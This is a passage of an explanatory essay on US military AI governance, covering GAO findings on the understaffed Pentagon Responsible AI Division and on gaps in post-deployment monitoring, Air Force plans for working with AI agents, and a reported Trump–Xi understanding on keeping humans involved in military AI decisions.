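The Pentagon has an office meant to help build justified trust, the Responsible AI Division. It had the task of speeding up adoption through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report of 14 October 2026 from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that only three of the office's ten authorised posts were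 filled in February. Officials expected to fill none of the others while the office was being reorganised. Of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 remained incomplete in April.

The division has three members, while the department reported 378 uses of AI in February. Though the services do most of the work of carrying out the policy, they rely on the centre for guidance and for sharing lessons. A council for that purpose did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four parts of the department told GAO that more collaboration would have helped them during that time. GAO wants the division to address its staffing needs and the council to have a formal charter that sets its duties and how often it meets.

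GAO also surveyed ten officials in charge of ten AI projects, including systems that recognise targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Ten projects out of several hundred are a tiny sample, and some were at an early stage. But everything in the snow example depends on monitoring, because without it the supplier might never hear about the destroyed drone and the brigade could not count the friendly flights it needs to restore the system.

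### Airmen and agents

The US Air Force wants its people to work with AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) wrote in September that leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with agents. Some of this is under way. According to War on the Rocks, Air Force headquarters is changing its flying publications to accommodate autonomous aircraft, and Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of guidance for flying them.

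Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the Air Force's equipment, has a plan dated 1 September with four phases: taking stock of its AI and data, organising, training and equipping. The command must meet the criteria for each phase before it starts the next, according to ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The plan concerns offices, data and careers rather than permission to fire, but a commander could use the same method to return a weapon to use after an error.

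Permissions are the part of these plans most relevant after an agent makes a bad call. Doctrine and training can make airmen comfortable with an agent, but comfort is a poor goal if it stays the same in all weather. A permission can specify the software version and weather it covers, and the evidence that would widen or end it. Airmen would then have a reason to rely on the agent in some situations and not in others, however comfortable they feel with it.

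### An understanding in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed human involvement in military AI decisions when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also described a broader rule that people should take part in any military decision AI makes.

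China's account was more cautious. Its foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, the Czech news site Centrum.cz reported. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The understanding does go further than Xi and President Biden's November 2024 statement, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons.

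Centrum.cz asked whether a person could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation, or would have to confirm each attack. If the rule covers only major military operations, it would leave the commander of the base in the snow free to restore automatic fire, since shooting down one small drone hardly counts as one. If it covers each attack, a gunner who watches and can stop the system might count as involved, or might have to approve every shot, which would let two more attackers through each month.
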